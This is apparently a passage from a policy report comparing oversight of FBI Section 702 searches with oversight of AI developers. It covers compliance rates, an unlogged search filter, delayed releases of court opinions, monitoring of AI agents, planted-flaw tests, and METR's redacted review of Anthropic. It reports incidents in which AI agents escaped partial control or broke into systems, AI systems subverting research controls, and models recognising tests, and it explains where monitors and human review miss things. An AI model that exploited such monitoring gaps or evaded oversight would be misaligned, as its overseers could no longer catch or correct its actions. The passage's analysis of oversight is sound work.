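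An agency can also raise its compliance rate without correcting any violations. Suppose it runs 5,000 difficult searches and 100 of them break the rules, for a compliance rate of 98%. If it then adds 45,000 routine searches that all follow the rules, the rate rises to 99.8%, even though there are still 100 violations.

Careless auditing also raises the reported compliance rate. Suppose 3% of searches break the rules and the auditors recognise two-thirds of the violations. They will report 98% compliance when the true rate is 97%. If they recognise only one-third, they will report 99%.

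One person's errors can distort the violation rate for a whole agency. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI searches that the lawyers reviewed broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood the procedures. Without that analyst's errors, the figure would have been 1.61%. Searching in batches can also distort the rate. According to the oversight board's staff, if two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the standard, all 50 searches count as violations.

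A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often violations occur. In one review, the lawyers examined a random sample of 498 searches that FBI staff had labelled as searches for foreigners and found four violations. That is a violation rate of 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%.

Two of those four were actually searches for Americans. The lawyers found another 64 in a larger review of 10,667 searches labelled as searches for foreigners. The department's full audit misses these searches because it covers only those that the FBI labels as searches for Americans. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9% and specifies that it covers "FBI-identified" searches, but few readers would see why that phrase matters.

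In these reviews, about 0.6% of the searches labelled as foreign were actually for Americans. If the FBI ran 200,000 searches labelled as foreign in a year, about 1,200 searches for Americans would be left out of both the official count and the full audit at that rate. The estimate is rough because the lawyers did not choose the field offices at random and one employee made more than half of the errors.

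### The searches that nobody logged

Since 2014, the FBI's main search system had included a filter that employees could use when reviewing messages to or from a foreign target. They could list everyone who had been in contact with that target, pick a name, including an American's, and read that person's messages. The system treated this as sorting results, so it did not log a search, require written reasons or check that a lawyer had approved.

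Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024. Because they have no access to the system, they learn about its features mainly by watching FBI staff use it during visits and training. They promptly told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and spent several months deciding whether using the filter counted as a search under the rules. In February 2025 they concluded that it did, and the FBI switched it off that month. The court explained in its March 2025 opinion that picking a participant "did not merely involve the sorting of the results of previous queries". The FBI later changed the filter so that it logs each use and shows users the usual questions, then switched it back on.

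ODNI (2025) published the court's opinion on 12 September, about 13 months after the lawyers' discovery. In the meantime it had reported 5,518 searches for 2024, and Just Security complains that the report did not mention the gap. By then the department had already decided that uses of the filter were searches. The report could have said in one sentence that the total was incomplete, without harming national security.

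Nobody can correct the figures now, because the system didn't record how often staff used the filter. The count for 2025 is also incomplete, since that reporting year began in December 2024, when the filter was still running.

Counting these uses of the filter could lower the compliance rate substantially. The lawyers normally treat a search for an American as a violation if nobody approved it in advance. By that test, nearly every use of the filter to pick out an American after April 2024 was a violation. If FBI staff used it that way 1,000 times during the year that the inspector general studied, adding those uses to the 9,089 logged searches would cut the compliance rate from 98.6% to about 89%. With 9,000 uses, the rate would be about 50%.

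The government says the filter did little harm. The results were nearly always a subset of what the employee's original search had found. Justice Department lawyers therefore thought that if the original search was proper, most, though not necessarily all, of the filtered searches would have met the basic standard too. They found no sign that anybody had used the filter to look up politicians or journalists, or purely to find evidence of a crime. The oversight board's staff agree that the privacy risk was probably minimal.

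Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) is much more critical, describing the FBI as evading the law. The centre, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the reported improvement in compliance cannot be taken at face value because nobody audited the filtered searches. In Senate testimony, its surveillance expert Elizabeth Goitein accepted that the available reports suggest a lower rate of violations, but called the missing searches "an enormous caveat" and pointed out that their number remains unknown (Goitein, 2026).

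"Evasion" is probably too strong a word, since the filter was four years old when Congress first defined a query in the statute, and nothing published suggests that staff chose it to avoid the rules. But the government's argument about subsets does not settle the matter, because an employee could start with a foreigner's messages, which needed no special approval, and then pull out everything involving one American. The approval rule exists to make somebody justify that step. The filter may well have done little harm to privacy, but it did considerable damage to the statistics.

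In 2021 the government reported that, over three months, the FBI had run no searches for information about Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court said this "strains credulity". A count of zero can mean either that staff never did the thing being counted or that they never labeled it as such.

The problem may have continued. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court had objected to filter tools at the FBI and the NSA in a March 2026 opinion that the government had not released. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the CIA also uses such a tool.

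An agency can lower the risk of such gaps by publishing its definition of what it counts and having reviewers look for activity the definition misses. Reviewers can't find a search by reading logs if the system never logged it. The lawyers found this one because they were in the room when somebody used it.

### What an AI developer could count

No AI developer publishes a compliance rate comparable to the FBI's, and it isn't obvious what such a rate would measure. A safety framework governs a few large decisions, such as whether to release a model, while AI agents inside the same company take an enormous number of small actions every day.

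A developer that released five models in a year and skipped a required test for one of them could report 80% compliance. Readers would learn far more from the name of the model and of the test. For the agents' actions, almost any rate would look superb, because nearly all of them are harmless. Four kinds of event seem worth counting separately:

| What went wrong | Out of what | What to publish |
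|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a step that its framework required | Releases and major training runs | Every case |
| An employee got around a rule on access or approval | All requests, including refused ones | The number, the rate and the reasons |
| An AI agent did something it had no permission to do | Agent sessions that somebody searched | The number, and how the search worked |
| Nobody reviewed a warning in time | All warnings from the monitoring system | How many are open, and the age of the oldest |

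A workable test is to count an AI agent's action as a violation if an employee who did the same thing would have broken company policy. This avoids having to settle whether an agent can break a rule, which is debatable because it never agreed to one. Intent should not matter. The Justice Department counts a mistyped phone number as a violation, and a developer should likewise count an accident that began with a badly configured test.

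In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that partly address this. One counts incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process or its controls. The other measures how well oversight performed on completed work, including how often human reviewers missed errors introduced by AI. They expect the second to take companies more effort than any other oversight measure they suggest. They also warn against relying on one number. If a company gave AI a bigger role in important decisions while more defects turned up in AI-produced work, the combination would be much more worrying than either trend alone.

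Some of these figures could reveal commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report them confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect the companies but also hide the worst performer.

So far, developers have mostly volunteered figures about monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* collects several. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went forward for review. Each company chose its own measures, so nobody can tell from these figures which one watches its agents more closely.

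In the year that the inspector general studied, the Justice Department's lawyers each week checked about 175 FBI searches for Americans, which were all the searches that the FBI had labelled as such. Anthropic's staff read fewer than a third as many items, from a vastly larger number.

Reading the 50 most suspicious transcripts is probably a better use of time than reading 50 at random, but the company would learn little about what the monitors failed to flag. A random sample would help only if it were large. If staff read 50 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of all transcripts contained a problem they would recognise. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 without finding a problem.

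### Incident disclosures as a record

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026 brought the first series of real incidents in which developers partly lost control of their AI agents. The incidents involved all the leading companies, and all began with models in internal use. A useful public record of each incident would include the date it happened, who noticed it and when, and when the company told officials and the public.

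Anthropic's 2026 disclosures include several of these details. Its own staff noticed all four break-ins by its models, the last while preparing files for METR. Without that preparation, they might have missed the last one for much longer.

Anthropic's two searches also show how little an incident rate can mean. The first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After the second, the total was four in about 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose. Anthropic did well to publish the size of both searches, because readers could otherwise have taken "three incidents" for a complete count.

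OpenAI's quickest disclosure of the year, its first announcement about Astra, took a day at most and concerned a capability. It is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would announce a mistake of its own, because a dangerous capability, unlike a broken rule, can be presented as a sign of technical success.

Legal deadlines cover only part of the delay. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, but both periods start only once the developer knows about the incident. A developer that rarely looks for incidents could therefore meet every reporting deadline. In the case of the FBI's filter, the lawyers took ten years to notice, and the public waited another 13 months.

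### Planting known flaws

Incident counts include only the incidents somebody noticed. One way to estimate what reviewers miss is to plant flaws in the material they normally review, without telling them which items are tests, and publish the share they fail to catch.

Airports have tested their screeners with fake threats for decades. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Undercover testers also try to carry fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that American screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have estimated that failure rate from the number of passengers who had boarded safely, because hardly any of them were carrying a bomb.

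US law similarly requires most clinical laboratories to analyse samples whose correct results the testing organisation already knows, typically five samples three times a year for each kind of test. Laboratories know which samples are tests, and some take extra care with them, although the law requires them to treat the samples like any patient's. When researchers from the Centers for Disease Control sent disguised samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories in the 1980s, many did much worse than they had on samples they knew were tests. The lesson for AI developers is to keep tests secret from the people and systems being tested.

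An outside reviewer at an AI developer might prepare 200 flawed items, such as code changes with a deliberate error or test reports that leave out a bad result. The reviewer would mix them into the normal queue, see which ones the company's staff and automated monitors caught, and remove them all before they could do damage.

Suppose the company catches 170 of the 200 planted flaws, so it misses 15%. If it found 34 real flaws over the same period, the best estimate is that there were 40 (34 divided by 0.85) and it missed about six. With 200 planted flaws, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 21%. With 20 planted and three missed, the range would be about 3% to 38%, which is too wide to be much use.

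The estimate also assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones. A company that designed its own test would be tempted to make it easy, because a harder test would make it look worse than its rivals. An outsider should therefore choose the flaws and give several companies sets of similar difficulty. AI models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, so the planted flaws would have to look ordinary to AI reviewers as well as to staff.

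Publishing the results carries little risk if the company withholds the details. Readers need to know that reviewers missed 15% of the errors in code, and the company can tell them this without releasing copies of the errors, which could show an attacker what gets past review.

Two independent reviews of the same material can give a similar estimate without anyone planting violations. Suppose one team finds 100 violations, another finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists. The second team found 60 of the first team's 100, so it seems to catch about 60% of violations. Its 80 would then be about 60% of the true total, so the total would be roughly 133. The teams found 120 between them, so about 13 would be on neither list.

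The FBI's internal auditors and the Justice Department's lawyers both review all the logged searches for Americans, so they could in principle do this calculation. But the inspector general judged a direct comparison of their results impractical, partly because each team's findings can influence the other's. The inspector general also recommended that the auditors stop duplicating the lawyers' work. This would save effort but lose the best available data for estimating how much the lawyers miss. Having both teams separately review a small random sample would take little work and still provide data for that estimate.

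### Measuring the wait for review

Even a monitor that catches every violation is little use if nobody reads its warnings. If 5,000 flags are waiting and staff review 50 a week, clearing the backlog will take nearly two years, even if no new flags arrive. If another 50 arrive each week, the backlog never shrinks, and if 60 arrive, it grows by more than 500 a year.

At Anthropic's reported pace, people would need 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, to read one week's flags. The company's automated filters close or set aside nearly all of the flags before a person reads them. The important questions are how often those filters discard a serious case and how long the remaining cases wait for human review. Planted flaws could help measure how often serious cases are discarded.

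A median review time can hide a backlog if it covers only completed reviews. A company might review 50 easy flags within a day, leave 4,950 difficult ones untouched, and truthfully report a median of one day. Companies should also publish how many flags are still open and how long the oldest has been waiting, and count flags that software closed separately from flags that a person read.

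## Redacting and releasing the findings

Before counts of violations, court opinions and reviewers' reports reach the public, somebody decides what to cut and when to publish. In US intelligence oversight, the executive branch usually makes both decisions, even for documents that criticise it. AI developers usually make the cuts themselves. Whoever makes these decisions can undo most of the reviewers' work by cutting or delaying findings, without changing any of them.

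Two cases from 2026 went wrong in different ways. The US government withheld an entire surveillance court opinion while Congress was deciding the future of the programme the opinion covered. Anthropic let METR publish a report on the pace of Anthropic's AI research a week after the work ended, but removed most of the best evidence.

### How a surveillance court opinion becomes public

The surveillance court's judges write classified opinions. Under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, reviews each significant opinion and publishes as much of it as practicable. The agencies it describes advise on which passages would damage security if released, so NSA officials help decide how much the public reads about the NSA's violations. These officials know best which details would alert a target, but they also have the most to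 lose if a frank opinion is published.

An opinion counts as significant if it contains a significant interpretation of the law. This can exclude an opinion finding that staff broke a clear rule, because the judge may not have interpreted anything. Opinions on the yearly Section 702 procedures nearly always include some interpretation, since the judge has to decide whether the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The director can also waive publication to protect national security. The Attorney General must then write a public summary of the court's interpretation and state that the summary is not part of the opinion.

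For almost nine years this duty had no time limit. In April 2024 Congress gave the government 180 days from the start of the review, but set no penalty for taking longer.

The executive order on classified information forbids officials to keep information secret to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment, but the official applying the order is often the one who would be embarrassed. The court can order an opinion published, though its rules let it send the text to the executive branch for redaction first. Outsiders can sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and a judge may then read the document in private and order its release. But judges seldom overrule the government about what would harm national security.

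The delays before 2026 varied a lot:

| Opinion | What the court found | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Some NSA rules violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment | August 2013 | 22 months |
| October 2018 | So did the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them | October 2019 | 12 months |
| April 2022 | The FBI had searched improperly for protesters, donors and others | May 2023 | 13 months |
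| April 2023 | The FBI's compliance was improving | July 2023 | 3 months |
| March 2025 | An FBI filter had let staff search without a log | September 2025 | 6 months |

The opinion with the best news for the government came out fastest, while the government was asking Congress to renew Section 702. That suggests the government may time releases to its advantage, but five opinions are too few to prove much, and it released the embarrassing 2022 opinion during the same debate. The table is better evidence that agencies can finish a review in three months when they want to.

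### The opinion of March 2026

The next opinion took longer than the law allows:

- 17 March: The court approves another year of Section 702 collection. Its opinion also objects to filter tools like the FBI's.
- April: The Justice Department gives Congress the classified opinion.
- 30 April: The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, tell the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they expect a public version within 15 days.
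- 15 May: The 15 days run out.
- 12 June: Section 702 expires after Congress fails to agree on an extension.
- 13 September: 180 days have passed since the court ruled.
- October: The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requests the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.
- 24 November: EPIC sues the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for failing to respond.

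The opinion was still secret when EPIC announced its lawsuit the next day.

Senators Cotton and Warner wrote the letter as a concession to their colleague Ron Wyden. His office presented it as a firm promise in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, and Wyden read it into the Congressional Record. But Cotton and Warner could only state what they expected. They could not publish the opinion by letter, and the officials who had the power to publish it let the date pass.

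Whether the government also broke the law depends on when its review began, because the 180 days run from then. If the review began on the day of the ruling, the deadline was 13 September. The senators wrote on 30 April that the review was already under way, so the deadline was 27 October at the latest. On 29 October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of "breaking the law to hide its misconduct". The part about breaking the law looks right.

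The second half, about motive, is harder to establish. The official explanation for the delay, as the senators describe it, is that the government was reviewing the opinion and would release it as soon as it could while protecting "sources and methods", the people and techniques that supply its intelligence. That is a good reason to remove passages but a poor one to withhold every page for eight months, since the government had already explained in September 2025 how the FBI's filter worked and could have published a summary if the full text was too sensitive.

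Wyden's explanation is that the government would rather Americans didn't learn about abuses, because those who do demand reform. The facts fit this explanation, but they also fit a slow bureaucracy that faces no penalty for lateness. If officials hoped secrecy would save Section 702, it failed. Legislators could read the opinion themselves, and some may have been less willing to defend the programme because they couldn't show the opinion to voters.

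Congress made its decision in June without a public debate about the court's objections. Members who had read the opinion couldn't quote it, and constituents couldn't ask about it. In November, supporters were trying again to renew the law, and the opinion was still unavailable. EPIC points out that the court's order is now the only legal document that allows the surveillance to continue. The order expires in March 2027, so if the delay lasted a few more months, the public wouldn't be able to read the legal basis for the programme until after that basis had expired.

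### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research and published the assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR neither requested nor received access to try them itself.

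METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score based on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that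 Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Someone with only the published numbers could argue that progress had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence it could not show. AP (2026) left out much of this uncertainty when it reported in one line that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

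The redactions matter even more for the question of what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the 80%. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

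progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour, and the company doubles its research compute to keep up. The extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Together they double progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If AI supplied only 80% of the growth in labour, and hiring supplied the rest, AI's share of the total gain would be 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. Tadepalli's estimate is also below half.

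The split between AI and compute matters for policy, even if AI deserves some credit because it led the company to buy the extra compute. Limits on research compute would slow a company down more if compute accounts for much of its progress. Anthropic's internal figures would help to settle the dispute, but Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

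### What Anthropic removed

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists what METR could not discuss: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

The most serious loss is probably the analysis behind METR's finding on bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That conclusion is alarming if true, and a government might reasonably act on it. Mowshowitz (2026) complained about the removal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), but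 still thought a redacted report much better than none.

Anthropic's reason was that the material could "accelerate other AI developers". This motive is partly commercial, but a company that thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast also has a safety reason not to teach its rivals how to speed up. The argument is convincing for a training technique but weaker for a forecast or a summary measure, from which a rival might learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it.

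A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic would keep assessing. The US government did better on this point with its surveillance opinion, since members of Congress at least received the whole text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

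Anthropic also narrowed what METR investigated. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this question midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore had no findings on it to redact, and readers could not have known about the change if METR had not disclosed it.

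### What a redaction statement can do

METR can tell readers whether a company removed material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. In its pilot with four companies earlier in 2026, METR stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In November, it stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. These statements give readers good reason to treat the November report more cautiously, when they might otherwise trust both reports equally.

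Such a statement depends on the reviewer's willingness to criticise its host. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

A company can also leave evidence out of a report without formally redacting it. In the spring, METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. But that part relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. A reviewer who looked only at redacted passages would have found no problem with the report. A reviewer can make a full comparison when it has both the redacted and unredacted versions,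 as METR (2025) did with Anthropic's first sabotage report. METR judged those redactions justified on balance.

Redaction statements would be more useful if they included two estimates, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on everything the reviewer saw. If METR would have estimated the acceleration at 1.5 from the public evidence and at 2 from all of it, readers would know how much of the estimate they were taking on trust. The secret evidence might instead have made METR more certain without changing its estimate, which would be equally useful to know. Publishing both numbers would rarely help a competitor.

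However careful a statement is, other experts cannot check the missing analysis for mistakes. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. METR had caught Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a "no". If METR made a similar mistake with the redacted data, only Anthropic could notice it.

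### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report shows how a summary can mislead even when no redactions are visible. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

The version that Anthropic gave METR was much less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to work out that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

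Both versions are compatible with a best guess of 1.97. But a reader of the public version would think Anthropic had considered the question and answered no, while a reader of the private version would think Anthropic didn't know.

Some of the promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* take effect only once AI doubles the overall pace of progress. The sentence in the risk report concerned a slightly different measure, but its "not yet" would have reassured anyone wondering whether Anthropic was near that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

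Anthropic could hardly have thought the more accurate wording was dangerous, since it had the right to redact METR's review and METR still published the comparison. The company also doesn't seem to have been hiding the acceleration in general, since its chief executive cited it in September as a reason to slow the industry down. It may simply have faced a close call and chosen the more convenient wording. Readers waited about twelve weeks for the correction, and got it only because an outsider had read both versions.

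Anthropic had tried to catch this kind of problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The check took 24 minutes, and the model's answer began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. A check this quick is worth running on every report, but the company still decides what to do with the answer, and Anthropic released the sentence about the factor of 2 despite the check.

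The 186-page report disclosed a lot overall, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for volunteering so much new and sometimes alarming information. That praise assumed the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which the report's length does not make more likely.

### Remedies

The surveillance opinion already had a 180-day deadline, so adding another would not have helped much. Even if the government had met the deadline, the opinion could have come out three months after Section 702 expired. A better rule would require release within 60 days, or 30 days before a scheduled expiry if that is sooner, and set a consequence for missing the deadline. Congress could, for example, forbid the court to approve the next year's procedures until the public has the last opinion. That would give officials a strong reason to release opinions on time, but it risks shutting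 down useful surveillance over a paperwork dispute. A milder version would let the court publish its own summary as soon as the deadline passed. METR's assessment came out promptly, so these rules would not have improved it. A deadline for METR's comparison of the two August risk reports would have helped, since Anthropic could have given METR the private version before publishing the public one.

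Giving the redaction decision to a neutral party would probably have changed both cases. The government has a panel that hears appeals over classified documents and often overrules the agency that wanted to keep them secret, but its members come from the executive branch, the president can reverse it, and it is slow. A judge of the surveillance court would be a better choice for the court's own opinions. The judge knows the material and has no violation to hide, and the agencies could explain which passages would endanger a source. For METR's report, the neutral party would need to understand AI research well enough to tell a dangerous detail from an embarrassing one, without working for a competitor, and very few people meet both conditions. An arbitrator might still be able to decide if METR and Anthropic brought only the passages they disputed, and if Anthropic had to explain how a rival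 would use each one.

Mandatory redaction statements would take less work and would have changed the surveillance case more. METR has already written one. If the court had been free to issue a similar note in April, it could have told the public that it had found serious compliance problems but approved the programme anyway, and that the government was reviewing the text. Voters would have had something definite to ask their senators about. For risk reports, the statement should also cover omissions and paraphrases. The reviewer would say whether someone who read only the public version would come away with a materially different view than someone who read the full version. For the August report, METR would apparently have said yes about the factor of 2.

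An unclassified summary gives readers more than a redaction statement because it covers the substance of the findings. A page explaining which rule the filter tools broke, at which agencies, and what the court ordered would have given readers most of what they needed before the June deadline. The law already allows a summary in place of the opinion, but it has the Attorney General, who is responsible for the FBI, write it. The August risk report illustrates the danger of letting an interested party write the summary. The judge or reviewer should write it, and the organisation should be able to object only to specific secrets in it. METR's public report was already much like such a summary, so this remedy would have added little there.

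Automatic later release would help most with the METR report. Most commercial secrets about AI research become outdated quickly, and faster progress makes this happen sooner. If Anthropic had agreed to publish the redacted evidence after 18 months, except for passages that METR agreed were still dangerous, other researchers could then have checked METR's reasoning. That would have been too late to affect decisions about the models of 2026, but METR would have known that experts were going to read its reasoning, and readers of its next report would have known how well the last one had held up. Automatic release would help less with the surveillance opinion, because US classified records generally become public automatically after 25 years, with exceptions, which would have been too late for the debate over Section 702.

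## Responding to documented violations

Publishing a violation changes nothing unless someone with power over the organisation acts on it. Overseers of the US intelligence agencies have responded to violations in five main ways.

| Response | Case | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a fix | FBI searches for Americans, 2018–19 | Surveillance court | The FBI changed its software, but violations continued |
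| Narrow the power | "About" collection, 2017 | NSA, under pressure from the court | The collection stopped for good |
| Suspend the power | NSA searches of phone records, 2009 | Surveillance court | The NSA got the power back after about six months |
| Punish individuals | The altered email in the Carter Page case | Federal prosecutors | An FBI lawyer got 12 months' probation |
| Let the law lapse | Section 702, June 2026 | Congress | Collection continued under existing court orders |

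In 2009 the court suspended the NSA's power to choose for itself which phone numbers to search, but let it keep collecting phone records in bulk. The court restored this power that September, after the agency had reviewed the whole system and reported its findings.

Prosecution is rarer still. Only the lawyer was convicted over the Page applications, because most of the errors in them came from carelessness, which is seldom a crime.

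### The end of "about" collection

Until 2017 the NSA collected some messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. The agency could pick up an email between two strangers to the target because one of them had pasted the address into it. Collecting messages "about" targets was especially likely to catch Americans with no connection to a target.

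After Judge Bates's 2011 ruling, the NSA agreed that its analysts would not search this part of the collection for Americans. In October 2016 the government told the surveillance court that analysts had been breaking the rule much more often than it had disclosed. The court blamed the late admission on an institutional "lack of candor" and delayed its yearly approval of Section 702 while the government looked for a solution.

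The NSA couldn't find a technical fix that satisfied everyone. In March 2017 it gave up "about" collection, although this meant losing some messages to and from its targets. The court approved the rest of the programme in April, and the agency said it would delete most of what it had already collected this way.

Publicity did little to end this kind of collection. The public had known about it since 2013, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had described it in detail in 2014, yet it went on for three more years. The public didn't learn about the broken search rule until May 2017, after the NSA had stopped. The court succeeded because the government needed its approval every year, and the court could withhold that approval without having to prove that anyone deserved punishment.

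In 2018, Congress allowed the NSA to resume the practice with the court's permission, but in 2024 it banned the practice outright. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA has not resumed it.

### What improved the FBI's searches?

The FBI's record is harder to explain, because the court, the Justice Department, Congress and the bureau all made changes within a few years. The best evidence favours the FBI's redesigned software as the explanation, though the bureau might never have redesigned it without pressure from the court.

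The FBI's first attempt to stop the violations failed. DOJ OIG, the office of the Justice Department's inspector general, reports that in response to the court's 2018 ruling, the FBI changed its systems in 2019 so that staff had to record a reason for each search for an American. It also wrote new guidance and training. The Justice Department's lawyers kept finding widespread violations, and the searches for protesters and campaign donors came after these changes.

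The reforms of 2021 and 2022, chiefly the changed default setting and the first approval rules, worked better. HSToday reports that the bureau's internal auditors then found 96% of searches compliant, up from 82% before the reforms.

The result came from the FBI's own auditors, who did not count the searches made with the unlogged filter. But the bureau announced the improvement in May 2023, before it adopted new disciplinary rules that June and before Congress changed the law in April 2024, so neither change can explain it.

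The 2021 software change did more than the 2019 one because it set a safer default, which stops unintended searches whether or not the user understands the standard. The 2019 change added a box asking for a reason, which doesn't help much when the person filling it in has misunderstood the standard.

The opinion about protesters and donors became public nearly two years after the FBI changed the default, so its publication could not have caused the 2021 changes. Earlier disclosures may have had some effect, and the FBI knew that Congress would soon have to vote on renewing Section 702.

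The published opinions probably mattered more in the House vote on requiring a warrant for most searches for Americans, an amendment that failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress did pass the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which turned several of the FBI's own policies, including yearly training, into legal duties. It also required prior approval for nearly every search for an American and a yearly report to Congress on how the bureau had disciplined staff. Because these rules are now law, a future director can't quietly drop them to save time.

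DOJ OIG (2025) found that violations had fallen substantially after a rise that began around 2016, and credited both the reforms since 2019 and the new law. But its review covered only about a year, and the office would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past" (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025).

A statute can also fail completely. Starting in 2018, the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. Goitein told the Senate that the bureau never complied in the rule's six years. The oversight board's staff agree that the FBI had never sought such an order by September 2023, though they mention only a handful of reported cases that required one.

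The 2024 law replaced this rule with a ban on searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, except to avert a threat to life or to meet a legal duty to preserve or hand over evidence. The Justice Department has reported no improper searches of this kind since. The FBI ran 1,081 evidence-only searches for Americans in 2025, compared with 114 in 2024. The 2025 figure may count the same search term more than once, and every search may have fitted an exception, but such a steep rise after the ban deserves a public explanation.

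It is easier to justify the FBI's June 2023 disciplinary rules than to tell how well they work. An employee who breaks the search rules through negligence loses access until they retake the training and meet with an FBI lawyer. Repeated negligence can lead to a transfer. An employee suspected of deliberate or reckless misuse loses access immediately and is investigated. Senior managers' bonuses depend partly on how well they monitor compliance.

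The inspector general thought these rules had "likely improved" compliance but couldn't measure by how much. The oversight board's staff worry that the rules have also discouraged some proper searches by making people fear punishment, and FBI employees warned the inspector general that this could cause the bureau to miss a threat.

### Why the expiry of Section 702 proves little

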